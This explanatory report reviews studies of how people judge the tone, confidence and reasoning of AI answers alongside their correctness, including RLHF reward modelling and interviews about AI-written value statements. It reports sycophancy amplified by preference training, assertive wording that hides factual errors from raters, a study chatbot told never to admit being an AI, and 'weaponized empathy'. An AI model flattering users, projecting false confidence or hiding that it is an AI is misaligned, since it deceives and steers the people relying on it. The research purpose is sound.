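# How people judge the tone and reasoning of AI answers alongside their correctness

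## The parts of an answer and the ways people judge it

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in ordinary prose. People use them to look up facts, learn and get advice, and they react to more than whether an answer is right. Two answers can make the same claim but differ in how friendly they are or whether they give reasons. Psychologists and computer scientists study how far such differences sway people. The differences also matter to developers, who train their systems partly on people's ratings of answers. If raters tend to score friendly answers higher, the next version is likely to be friendlier, whether or not it is more accurate.

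### One question, several answers

The examples below use a factual question, "Do antibiotics cure a cold?", and a request for advice, "I shouted at my sister over dinner. Should I apologise?" Each row changes one part of the plain answer and keeps the rest as close to the original as possible.

| Part changed | Do antibiotics cure a cold? | Should I apologise to my sister? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No, they don't. | Yes, you should apologise. |
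| Stance | Yes, they do. | No, you shouldn't apologise. |
| Degree | No, not in the slightest. | It would be slightly better to apologise than not. |
| Expressed confidence | I think not, but I'm not sure. | I'm not at all sure, but I think you should apologise. |
| Tone | Colds are miserable, poor you! No, they don't. | That sounds like a rotten evening. You should apologise. |
| Justification | No, they don't. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act on bacteria. | You should apologise. She'll remember the shouting long after she forgets the argument. |

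An answer's stance is the position it takes, and its degree is how strongly it takes that position. Expressed confidence is how sure the answer sounds, whether or not it is right. Tone is how it addresses the reader, and justification is any reasons or evidence it gives. Researchers also count surface features such as length, headings and lists, which are called style here.

Degree and expressed confidence are easy to confuse. A friend can be certain that an apology would be slightly better than silence, or merely suspect that the quarrel calls for a very large apology. People notice these differences. In *AI and My Values* (2026), Yun, Su and Wang found that people interviewed about a chatbot's attempts to speak for them judged degree and justification as well as content.

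### When manner should count

An answer that says antibiotics don't work against colds is correct whether its tone is kind or rude. Readers can reasonably find the rude answer unpleasant, but they are mistaken if they take the rudeness as a sign that the claim is false.

Expressed confidence, if it is honest, can help readers decide which answers to check. Suppose a system's "I'm sure" answers are right 95 times in 100 and its "I think" answers 60 times in 100. Someone who double-checks only the "I think" answers is checking the ones more likely to be wrong. If the system sounds sure of everything, its wording no longer helps readers pick out those answers, and it misleads anyone who still relies on it. Reasons can also help when the reader can check them.

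Yun and colleagues distinguish beliefs (what a person takes to be true), values (what they consider important) and preferences (what they choose over something else). Evidence can in principle settle a factual question, but the answer to a value question depends on what matters and how much. Most requests for advice involve both. Advice about a quarrel with a sister, for example, depends on whether she is still angry, which is a fact, and on whether peace in the family is worth swallowing some pride, which is a value judgment.

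On such questions, how strongly an answer recommends something is part of its meaning. "It would be slightly better to apologise" and "you absolutely must apologise" are different advice, and people following them would act differently. Yun and colleagues had people rate text written in their name from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me". A statement can match someone's position on a question and still misrepresent them by being far too vehement.

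Tone also matters in advice because it affects the person who asked. Someone already ashamed may take a cold "you should apologise" as a scolding and stop reading, when a gentler version might have led them to apologise. Warmth can also do harm if it replaces the advice. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as the tendency to affirm a user's stance even when that conflicts with accuracy or sound judgment. The fault is in the stance the answer takes, so even a curt answer can flatter the user by agreeing, and an answer can be warm while disagreeing.

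Readers often skip this kind of sorting, and a theory from social psychology tries to explain when. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986), where "elaboration" means careful thought about the arguments, proposes that people want correct opinions but cannot scrutinise everything. They may weigh the arguments (the central route), go by a surface cue such as the speaker's expertise or charm (the peripheral route), or do some of both. Cues matter more when people are less motivated or less able to think about the arguments, so even a keen reader relies on them when the subject is beyond her. Opinions that come from weighing arguments tend to last longer and to predict behaviour better. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), 145 students heard a recording in favour of a compulsory final-year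 exam. The quality of the arguments had more effect on students who thought the exam might start the following year, and the expertise of the source had more effect on those who thought it was ten years off. The number of arguments can also act as a cue. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites a finding that people who were apparently not scrutinising a message agreed with it more when it gave nine arguments than when it gave three. The model has critics. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) describes an experiment by Areni and Lutz in which Petty and Cacioppo's "strong" and "weak" arguments differed in how desirable the promised outcomes were, but not in how probable they were. Some people who seemed to be weighing evidence may therefore have been responding to better promises. Kitchen, Kerr and colleagues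 (2014), in *The elaboration likelihood model*, also question how well the theory fits present-day media.

### What a study can measure

A woman with a cold might read a rude answer saying that antibiotics won't help. She may dislike it, and her rating of it in a study would be recorded as low liking. She may still think it accurate. This is perceived correctness, which can differ from the answer's actual accuracy. If she already knew about antibiotics, the answer doesn't change her belief (researchers also call a change of belief persuasion). She may also ask her doctor for antibiotics anyway, which would show no reliance, since reliance means acting on an answer or adopting it.

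People also form an attitude of trust towards the system itself under uncertainty. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) makes the usual distinction between this attitude and reliance, which is a choice about behaviour. Studies of values often include perceived alignment, a person's judgment that a system reflects their values. Yun and colleagues distinguish this from actual alignment, since a persuasive explanation can make a system seem more aligned with a person's values without making it so.

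These measures can differ because different things affect them. Petty and colleagues report in a footnote that students' ratings of the speaker's voice in the exam experiment had almost no correlation with their agreement (r = .04). *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes interviews with students who trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems. They rated the experts as more knowledgeable but found it socially easier to turn to an AI system, so raising their trust in the experts would not remove the social obstacle to asking them.

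In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) took several measures in one experiment. They gave 407 people in Britain a story about a fictional city with a flooding problem. In the story, a panel of experts recommended setting aside a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI assistant that put forward counterarguments, and afterwards made both judgments again.

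Every participant got the same counterarguments, but the wording was either neutral or warm (praise for the question, plus emojis), and either plain or framed around the participant's own work, studies or hobbies. Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion by how much confidence in the experts dropped, and reliance by the second decision. Warm wording alone made the drop about 7 points smaller, and framing alone had nearly the same effect. With both, persuasion was roughly the same as with the neutral, plain version. Decisions didn't follow this pattern, as 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it in every version. Neither warmth nor framing detectably changed trust.

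A researcher who measured only confidence would have concluded that warmth weakens an AI system's influence, but the study found no effect of warmth on decisions. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a shift of a few points may be too small to change a yes-or-no choice, and that participants had little reason to rely on warmth because they had nothing at stake. Both results are uncertain. The separate effects of warmth and framing on confidence were no longer significant after the analysis accounted for answer length and readability, and failing to detect a difference in decisions does not prove that there was none.

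A study can show convincingly that people relied on an AI without showing that they were right to do so. In the flood-barrier story, neither side had a correct answer, so the switches show that people were influenced but not whether they made better or worse choices. Even when there is a correct answer, a count of how often people agreed with the AI doesn't distinguish between those who followed good advice, those who followed bad advice, and those who already held the same view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes this point about trust and reliance measures generally. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments in which explanations increased reliance without improving the decisions that people and AI made together, and others in which citations raised trust although they gave the claim little support.

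A study's setting also limits how far its findings apply. In classic studies of reliance, a person accepts or overrides a single recommendation. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) observes that someone using a chatbot rewords the question, refines the reply and combines bits of several answers. There may therefore be no single moment of acceptance to count. Logs of real conversations capture these exchanges but leave out most of what the user privately believes and later does.

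### From ratings to trained systems

Ratings matter beyond research because developers turn them into a training signal. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt, often two at a time, and pick the better one. Records of such choices are preference data. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score $r$, so that differences in score predict the choices. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, the probability that answer A beats answer B is

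$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer an even chance of winning, and a one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance. In the last step, developers adjust the conversational model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is how strongly the training favours high scores.

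Suppose a model gives warm and blunt answers equally often, and the two are equally accurate, but warm ones score one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the share of warm answers rises from 50% to about 73%. With $\beta = 3$, it rises to about 95%, so a modest preference among raters leads the model to give warm answers almost every time.

The reward model can learn which answers raters prefer without data on their reasons. If raters like thorough answers, and thorough answers happen to have more headings, training can make headings more common even if no rater cared about them. But this kind of training reweights what the answering model already produces, so a trait grows only if it varies among that model's answers and is over-represented in the high-scoring ones.

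Correctness affects ratings only to the extent that raters notice it and care about it. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in model answers while a different group scored the same answers for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, possibly because they take more work to spot than refusals. In a further experiment, they found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its quality score. This doesn't show that assertiveness raises scores, because better answers may simply sound more assertive. They also noticed that Llama 2, which was trained with a large amount of preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from a handful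 of 2023 models.

The evidence on sycophancy is more direct. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user voices a wrong belief, generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they then drew several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more answers made agreement more common on those prompts and correction more common on the rest, which were the majority. Preference training therefore makes a system sycophantic on prompts where the scores favour agreement, but not on others.

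For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem by scoring correctness directly, with software tests for code or a proof checker for mathematics. No such checker exists for questions such as whether someone should apologise to her sister, so the score has to come from people's judgments, written rules, or a language model that grades the answers in people's place (an "LLM judge").

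## Interviews with people whose values an AI tried to express

In 2025, Yun and colleagues used a method they call the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT) to interview twenty people about answers that an AI had written in their names. The AI also filled in a values questionnaire for each person and explained its choices, and the participants said what it had got right and wrong. People know their own values better than they know most facts, so the participants could judge the answers without looking anything up, though some discovered during the interview that their judgments could be wrong.

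### A month of texting and a questionnaire

The participants were 20 to 29 years old, with an average age of about 23. Yun and colleagues found them through personal and professional contacts. The group included a medical student, a historian and a café cashier, and together they named 15 cultural identities.

Each participant texted a chatbot called Day, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed Day to chat like a close friend, bring up new topics and never admit to being an AI. They left values out of the instructions because they wanted the subject to come up in ordinary talk about work, food, games and family. On average, people sent 159 messages over 24 days.

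Participants also filled in the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He defines values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. His theory lists 19 of them, including achievement, tradition, pleasure and care for nature. The questionnaire has three items for each value, 57 in all. Each item describes someone, for example "It is important to her to be wealthy", and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale, where 2 means "not like me", 3 "a little like me" and 5 "like me".

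Some people give high ratings to nearly everything. To correct for this, the score for a value is the average of its three items minus the person's average over all 57:

$$\text{score for a value} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + x_3}{3} - \bar{x}$$

A woman who answers 4 to all three wealth items but averages 4.5 over the whole questionnaire gets a corrected wealth score of −0.5. The corrected scores show which values matter more to her than others, but not how strongly she holds her values overall, since adding a point to every answer would leave the scores unchanged.

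Finally, each participant wrote three questions they would use to decide whether a new acquaintance could become a friend. One asked what love means, and another asked how people make up with someone they have wronged.

The video interviews lasted about 90 minutes and began with a map of the topics the AI had picked out of each person's chats. Eighteen of the twenty participants agreed that the map represented their values accurately, but several called it partial. One participant, P7, said that if she kept talking about her job, Day's impression of her would come only from her job.

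### Four answers to each question

Participants then rated answers to five questions on the questionnaire's scale of 1 to 6. Two questions were the same for everyone, one about what the wealthy owe society and the other about whether a thriving society needs close communities more than individual freedom. The other three were the participant's own. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote four answers to each question, all in the first person. One drew on the participant's chats with Day, and another drew only on their 19 value scores. A third used random value scores, and a fourth followed an instruction to take the opposite of the participant's views. The answers came in shuffled order, and participants learned which was which only after rating all of them.

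| What the answer drew on | Wealth | Community or freedom | Own three questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with Day | 4.80 (1.24) | 4.95 (1.00) | 4.83 (1.25) | 77% |
| Value scores | 4.85 (1.31) | 4.50 (1.32) | 4.62 (1.22) | 73% |
| Random scores | 3.55 (1.28) | 3.35 (1.46) | 3.70 (1.42) | 51% |
| Opposite views | 2.85 (1.31) | 3.10 (1.59) | 2.27 (1.36) | 35% |

The figures are average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets. To get the percentages, Yun and colleagues subtract 1 from the average rating and divide the result by 5. An overall score of 77% therefore means that the average rating was about three quarters of the way up the scale, not that people accepted 77% of the answers.

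Participants clearly preferred the answers meant to represent them to the opposite ones. The gap was smaller on the two shared questions than on their own, perhaps because people could see merit in both sides. P6 laughed when he found he had given a 6 to both an answer in his name and its opposite, and said the two didn't contradict each other. The random answers scored close to the middle of the scale. Some participants gave them middling marks for being "nice", or general enough to fit anyone.

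The closest comparison is between the chat-based answers and those based on value scores. For the first, the AI had access to people's phrases, hobbies and fears, while for the second it had only 19 numbers. Yet the chat-based answers led by only 0.21 points on people's own questions and trailed by 0.05 on wealth. Their largest lead was 0.45, on the question about community. The paper reports no significance tests for these gaps, and the smaller ones could easily be due to chance, given that there were only twenty raters and their ratings varied so much.

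That is surprising, because Yun and colleagues counted thirty notable comments about manner, more than on any other theme. P12 was struck that the AI "got my tone". P2 objected to a clumsy attempt at Italian slang, and P16 said that the answers "sound like me, but they don't really sound like people". The researchers give the typical complaint as "that's what I believe, but I wouldn't say it that way". Either manner affected the ratings less than the number of comments suggests, or the answers based on value scores already sounded casual enough for participants.

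The ratings don't show which of these explanations is right, because a single number covered both belief and voice. The researchers chose a single rating after people in a pilot test judged the two together. An answer that got only the belief wrong could therefore get the same rating as one that got only the voice wrong.

The opposite answers can differ in tone as well as values, which makes it harder to tell what participants were judging. In one published example, the chat-based answer begins "Hmm, that's a tough one" and favours community. The opposite answer favours individual freedom, but in stiff, formal prose with phrases such as "I would posit". The participant gave the first answer 6 and the second 2. The low rating could reflect an objection to the individualism, the prose, or both.

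An answer could even get a fact about the participant wrong and still score well as "like me", evidently provided that the mistake was understandable. One of P16's own questions was about MBTI, a test that sorts people into personality types. The AI guessed that she was an INFJ, an introverted type. She told the interviewers that she was the extroverted version, but found the guess fair because Day knew her only from a chatroom. She was the only participant to ask about MBTI, and the published rating of that answer is 6 out of 6.

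### The AI's questionnaire against their own

In the last part of the interview, participants saw how the AI had filled in the values questionnaire for them. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had read each person's chats and answered all 57 items as that person. It gave a score, a confidence level and a short explanation for every item.

The AI's score matched the person's own exactly on 30.1% of items and came within one point on 63.6%. If both had picked numbers from 1 to 6 at random, their scores would have matched exactly about 17% of the time (6 of 36 possible pairs) and come within one point about 44% of the time (16 of 36).

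The AI did better than random picking, but that is a low bar because people don't spread their answers evenly. If 40% of someone's answers were 5s and another 40% were 4s or 6s, a program that always answered 5 would give the exact answer 40% of the time and come within one point 80% of the time, without using any information about the person. Yun and colleagues don't compare the AI with such a guess, so their figures can't show how much it had learned about each individual. On independence of thought, for example, 74.6% of the AI's scores were within one point, but weighted kappa, a statistic that allows for chance agreement, was only 0.01. Most participants probably rated independence highly and the AI did too, without identifying who valued it more.

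Results also varied between values. The AI came within one point 79% of the time on achievement and on being dependable, but only 49% of the time on wealth, not far above random picking. It tended to overestimate how much people valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. The percentages in the published table fit 63 comparisons per value, although twenty people answering three items per value would give 60. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

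Before they saw any of these scores, participants compared charts of their values without knowing where each chart came from. In the last comparison, one chart came from their own questionnaire and the other from the AI's version. Fifteen of the twenty (75%) said their own represented them better. Twenty fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the preference is probably real, though the sample is small. The charts used the corrected scores, which leave out overall strength, so the preference doesn't show that the AI misjudged how strongly people felt.

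The five who chose the AI's chart gave different explanations. P2 found she had misread some of the questions. P5 attributed her choice to being Korean, saying that Koreans always pick something in the middle. She thought she might answer in a more opinionated way next time, "like the AI did". P14 felt the AI did best on the items he had found most ambiguous.

Perceived alignment is hard to separate from actual alignment in this study because every measure of people's values depends on their own account of them. Ratings, chart choices and interview remarks all measure perceived alignment. The agreement figures compare the AI with what people said about themselves, which can also be wrong. For example, P16 hesitated over an item about wanting her country to be "secure and stable" because she wondered whether agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. Her score on that item may reflect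 her feelings about the party as much as her feelings about security.

At the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, and 7 agreed that it can have them, even though the AI had been off by two points or more on over a third of the items. Apparently, people can be impressed by a system that often misjudges them. The researchers warn that a system could mirror someone's values perfectly and still act against that person's interests. They call one version of this "weaponized empathy", in which an AI's apparent understanding of people is used to steer them.

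*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) revisits the same interviews and adds that the AI changed how participants saw themselves. If so, asking people whether an AI understands them can change the view of themselves that they judge the AI against.

### Too strong, or simply wrong

After the blind comparison, participants could read the AI's explanation for each item. P12 said of one score, "a good try, but 6 is not the number I'd give". P3 paid attention to the strength of a score even when the AI had got it right. He and the AI had both given 5 to the item about a secure and stable country, although he and Day had never discussed national security. The AI had inferred its score from his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. P3 was pleased that it hadn't given a 6, because he had also talked about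 the horrors of nationalism and didn't want to come across as a mindless flag-waver.

In P10's case, the AI seems to have simply overestimated how strongly an item described her. The item was "It is important to her that no one should ever shame her". The AI scored her 6 ("very much like me") with a stated confidence of 95%, while she had given herself 3 ("a little like me"). Both scores mean that the description fits her to some extent. The AI's main evidence was her remark that "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist".

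But P10 added that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. She was describing embarrassment she felt inside, while the questionnaire groups this item with others about public image and humiliation. P12 made the same complaint about his own score. On this reading, the AI mistook private awkwardness for worry about reputation, and lowering the score from 6 to 4 would not have corrected that mistake.

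The AI made a different kind of mistake with P19. On an item about wanting the power to make people do what one wants, it gave him 5 ("like me"), but he had given himself 2 ("not like me"). It based this score on how he liked to "psychoanalyse" the chatbot and provoke reactions from it, which it interpreted as a taste for control. According to Yun and colleagues, the explanation sounded like something he would have typed, but it overstated how much he valued power.

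"Overstated" is too mild a word, because the AI's step from 2 to 5 changed P19's stance from not wanting power over others to wanting it. P19 could see this because he knew his own views. A friend reading the same text would have recognised his voice and might well have taken it as good evidence of his views.

### Reasons people rejected and reasons that won them over

P1 had rated the importance of being wealthy to him as 5. The AI rated it as 2, partly because he had told Day about a cheap but good kebab he had eaten for lunch. "Why is this related to wealth?" he asked. "It feels super forced."

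The AI had trouble with wealth in general. Its scores on the three wealth items were inconsistent with one another. It seemed to treat wanting the power that money brings, wanting to be rich and wanting to show off expensive things as separate matters, while people usually gave them similar scores. P1's case was simpler, because one lunch is very little evidence of how much money he wants.

P6 had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5. The AI scored him 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats, and explained, writing as him, that it was "not really something I think about". This time he conceded: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

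The AI had taken P6's silence about national stability as evidence that he didn't care about it. But he could easily want a stable country and never mention it to a chatbot that asks about his day, just as people rarely tell their friends that they value clean drinking water. Yun and colleagues call P6's reaction automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgment over one's own.

They may be right, but P6 might instead have given himself 5 because wanting a stable country seems like the proper answer, and realised only later how little he cared. He said that people can fill in a survey in ways that make them feel better. He also came to think that the AI sometimes captured his real position better than he had, for instance his wish to be rich. Neither he nor the researchers could check this independently. Experiments that give people deliberately false rationales can better show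 when an explanation has misled someone.

P9 reacted similarly to an item about caring for nature, on which she had given herself 5 and the AI had given her 2. She decided the lower score was fair in a sense, because she cared about nature but did little for it.

The AI turned a 5 into a 2 in all three cases, yet P1 rejected the change while P6 and P9 came to accept it. One difference was in the reasons the AI gave. P1 could see at once that a kebab had nothing to do with wealth. The flaw in P6's explanation was easy to miss, because he and Day really hadn't discussed national security, and the AI inferred from this that he didn't care about it. The wording may also have helped, since the AI wrote its explanations in the first person, almost as if P6 were describing his own views.

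This is the study's best evidence that reasons affect people's judgments, but it is much weaker than evidence from an experiment. The three people judged different items, and P1 may simply have been surer about money than P6 was about national security.

Explanations sometimes helped participants too. P17 realised from reading them that he had misunderstood some questions. Yun and colleagues would keep explanations but make them easier to challenge by giving the case for and against each score, showing uncertainty and linking to the messages the score was based on. For P6, that might have meant pointing out that the chats contained no evidence either way.

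### Did strength and reasons count separately?

Yun and colleagues conclude that degree and justification matter as well as content, and the interviews make this plausible. P3 and P12 cared about a single point on the scale, and P1 thought the AI's reason was absurd in its own right. Yun and colleagues also include associations, the links the AI draws between parts of a person's life, such as P3's games and his politics.

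It is unclear how much each of these matters, because the study never varied the strength of a value on its own, and its clearest disagreements about strength also involved other mistakes. P10's came with a misunderstanding about shame, and P19's score reversed his position. A direct test would give people two statements with the same voice and reasons, one saying that security matters a little to them and the other that it matters enormously, and ask which was more like them.

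The set-up also drew attention to the features that participants mentioned. The interviewers set out to discuss the difference between values and voice. In the last part, the screen showed the AI's score beside the participant's own, marked the pair as similar or different, and gave the AI's reasoning underneath. Anyone shown a 6 next to their own 3 is likely to comment on strength. People can notice strength and reasoning when the comparison is laid out for them, but it is less clear whether they would do so in an ordinary chat.

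The sample also limits the findings. The participants were young, comfortable with technology and recruited through the researchers' contacts, and many were moving to another country or starting a degree or a job. People with more settled views might have been less swayed by the AI's explanations. The AI models are from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes like the kebab one, but a more fluent model could also be more persuasive.

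Participants were also judging text written on their behalf, rather than answers to questions they had asked. A text message sent to your sister in your name fails if it sounds like a solicitor's letter, but advice on whether to text her can still be good if it sounds that way. The complaints about voice may therefore be a poor guide to how people judge ordinary answers, where nobody expects the AI to sound like them. The findings about strength and reasons are more likely to carry over, because both matter in either setting.

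### Telling a person's voice from their opinions

Other research suggests that an imitation can match a person's voice without matching their opinions, or the reverse. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, had ten groups of three people who knew each other play a guessing game. One player chatted by text with the other two, who were anonymous. One of those two was a named friend behaving normally, and the other was pretending to be that friend. In group interviews afterwards, players said they had relied on writing habits such as word choice, on signs of personality and on facts about the person's life.

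Players discussed far-fetched problems, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so anyone's politics or moral views had little chance to come up. Players still found plenty to judge by. The researchers describe the interview findings as exploratory because they agreed on the categories through discussion and have no measure of how consistently different people would have applied them.

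The same paper describes an earlier project that used about ten years of a volunteer's private messages. Further training on the messages better reproduced the volunteer's everyday chat style, while systems that looked up relevant messages did better on opinions and preferences. An acquaintance who judges a system only by its voice could therefore be misled about how well it reflects the volunteer's opinions and preferences. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite 19 studies in which AI "twins", built from more than 500 of a person's survey answers, predicted that person's other responses only weakly (r = 0.20).

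A single "like me" rating can't show which part a system has got right, but better questionnaires are starting to appear. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, point out that VAPT is a way of conducting interviews and hasn't been validated as a scale. Their own 13-item scale measures separately whether a system seems to understand what matters to the user and whether its actions reflect that. For example, a user could feel that an assistant knew why she preferred the train and still be annoyed that it booked a flight. None of the items covers tone or how strongly a system puts things. They also mention a scale for AI companions that separates agreement with a user's opinions from similarity in communication style, but nobody has yet established whether it works for other kinds of AI.

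People don't always want an exact likeness. P14 noticed that the AI had copied his habit of starting sentences with filler words, and resolved to stop. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) includes interviews about chatbots modelled on their users. Several people said they would rather talk to an improved version of themselves, and one wanted "a person that I want to become". But a clone that strayed too far from the original would no longer be believable as a version of them.

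Resemblance may also affect how people take advice. Many participants in *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a study of similar chatbots for mental health support, felt that their clone's recommendations closely matched what they would have done themselves, which made them more receptive. It didn't work for everyone, because some participants couldn't forget they were talking to a machine.

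## Experiments on confident and hesitant wording

In the interviews, an answer's tone and content often changed together, so it was hard to tell which had lowered a rating. In an experiment, researchers can change the wording themselves and compare people's reactions, as Hosking and colleagues did in 2023 by varying how confident an answer sounded.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to set the tone of models' answers. They asked for "cautious, defensive and uncertain" answers in one version and authoritative, persuasive ones in another. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides with these instructions and without any instruction about tone. Crowdworkers, who were asked to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked each answer for factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers more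 carefully themselves to estimate the true error rate.

| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked errors most often in the hesitant answers, which had the fewest errors by the researchers' count. They marked almost none in the assertive answers, though nearly a quarter of those contained a factual error.

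The hesitant answers were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, the hesitant version of one model wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead, which is a poor answer but not necessarily a false one.

Crowdworkers may have taken hesitation as a sign of error. They may also have disliked the hesitant answers, which got the lowest quality scores, and marked them down for everything. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this general marking down when they showed crowdworkers answers that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers marked these as less factual as well as less relevant, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true. Other changes of style had less effect on the error counts. Crowdworkers marked errors about equally often in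 answers written in simple words and in technical language.

The researchers' counts are less reliable than the crowdworkers'. Their 300 answers covered five styles, so each percentage is probably based on about 60 answers, and the gap between 12.5% and 20.3% could be a difference of only half a dozen answers. The researchers also acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. The comparison leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the hesitant instruction, but including them doesn't change the conclusions much.

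More seriously, the instructions changed what the answers claimed as well as how they sounded. To isolate the effect of confidence, researchers have to keep the claims the same.

### The same answer with a different confidence cue

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran such an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong; the wrong answer about the drug, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

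Most participants also saw a cue that the chatbot had high or low confidence. One group saw a label, another a speech bubble, and a third a percentage (85% or 30%). A fourth saw source icons and a sentence in the answer, for example that plant experts agreed or that few sources gave the same instructions. Warren and colleagues assigned the cues at random, so the cues carried no information about whether the answer was right.

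People rated answers with a high-confidence cue 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and those with a low-confidence cue 3.62. The same participants gave right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so a random cue affected accuracy ratings about as much as actual correctness did. Both effects were small, and people were poor at spotting errors, rating even wrong answers above the middle of the scale.

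This result supports Hosking and colleagues' main finding that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy, but suggests that the effect of confidence alone may be modest. The two studies used different measures, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared directly. Warren and colleagues also found no sign that the effect depended on the kind of cue or the topic. This is a little surprising because, in their separate survey of 1,000 AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot lacks confidence about health, compared with 42% for games and role-play.

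Participants then learned whether the answer was right. On average, their trust in the chatbot rose by 0.45 points if it was and fell by 1.42 if it wasn't. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more after high-confidence cues (0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident mistake especially harshly, and they recommend erring on the side of caution. But people who had seen a high-confidence cue tended to start with more trust, so they had more to lose. A drop from 4 to 2 is larger than a drop from 3 to 2, but both leave a person with the same level of trust in the chatbot.

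### Switching sides and shifting towards the AI

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured whether AI responses changed people's minds, which accuracy ratings don't show. They asked 304 Americans for their views before and after reading an AI's response. Each participant judged 12 factual claims and 12 controversial opinions that people had posted on Reddit, using a slider from 0 ("certainly false" or "completely disagree") to 100 ("certainly true" or "completely agree"). Participants couldn't choose 50, so they had to take a side.

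The responses were either brief, with one source and one key fact, or detailed, with at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. They had three levels of confidence. Low-confidence responses contained hedges, such as "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro" for the site of the 2016 Olympics. High-confidence responses used phrases such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence responses were worded plainly, with neither. The AI was always right on factual claims, though participants didn't know this. On opinions, it supported the participant's view half the time and opposed it half the time.

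Wu and colleagues subtract 50 from each slider setting, so that a positive number means the person accepts the claim and a negative one means they reject it. Call the first setting $x_i$, the second $x_p$ and the AI's stance $a$, which is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. A belief switch happens when someone changes sides:

$$x_i \cdot x_p < 0$$

Suppose a woman reads that the 2016 Olympics took place in London and sets the slider at 60. The AI replies that they took place in Rio, and she moves it to 20. Subtracting 50 from each rating gives 10 and −30. Their product, −300, is negative, so she has switched.

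Belief shift is how far a person moves towards the AI's stance, whether or not they change sides:

$$\text{belief shift} = a \cdot (x_p - x_i)$$

Suppose a man sets the slider at 80 for the opinion that zoos should close. The AI argues against it, and he moves to 65. His values are 30 and 15, so he hasn't switched sides, but he has shifted −1 × (15 − 30) = 15 points towards the AI. The woman's shift is −1 × (−30 − 10) = 40 points.

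These 15 and 40 points measure slightly different things. The slider records how likely someone thinks a factual claim is to be true, but for an opinion it records how much they agree, which is closer to what this report calls degree. The man might be as certain as before but now hold a milder view.

Participants also rated how much the AI had influenced them. The table gives averages for each task and each level of confidence.

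| | Belief shift, in points | Influence people reported, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 15.4 | 66.6 |
| Opinions | 10.9 | 54.5 |
| Hedged wording | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Plain wording | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Assertive wording | 13.2 | 61.9 |

People moved further towards the AI on facts than on opinions, and they were also more likely to switch. Agreement rates rose by similar amounts, from 63.3% to 80.0% on facts and from 50.0% to 65.2% on opinions. But participants started with fewer disagreements on facts, so the rise equals almost half of the initial disagreements on facts, compared with less than a third on opinions.

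Detailed responses more than doubled the odds of a switch and added about 3.7 points to the shift. Some of this is reasonable, since two good sources are better evidence than one. But participants were told not to look anything up, so they couldn't check whether the extra sources supported the claims.

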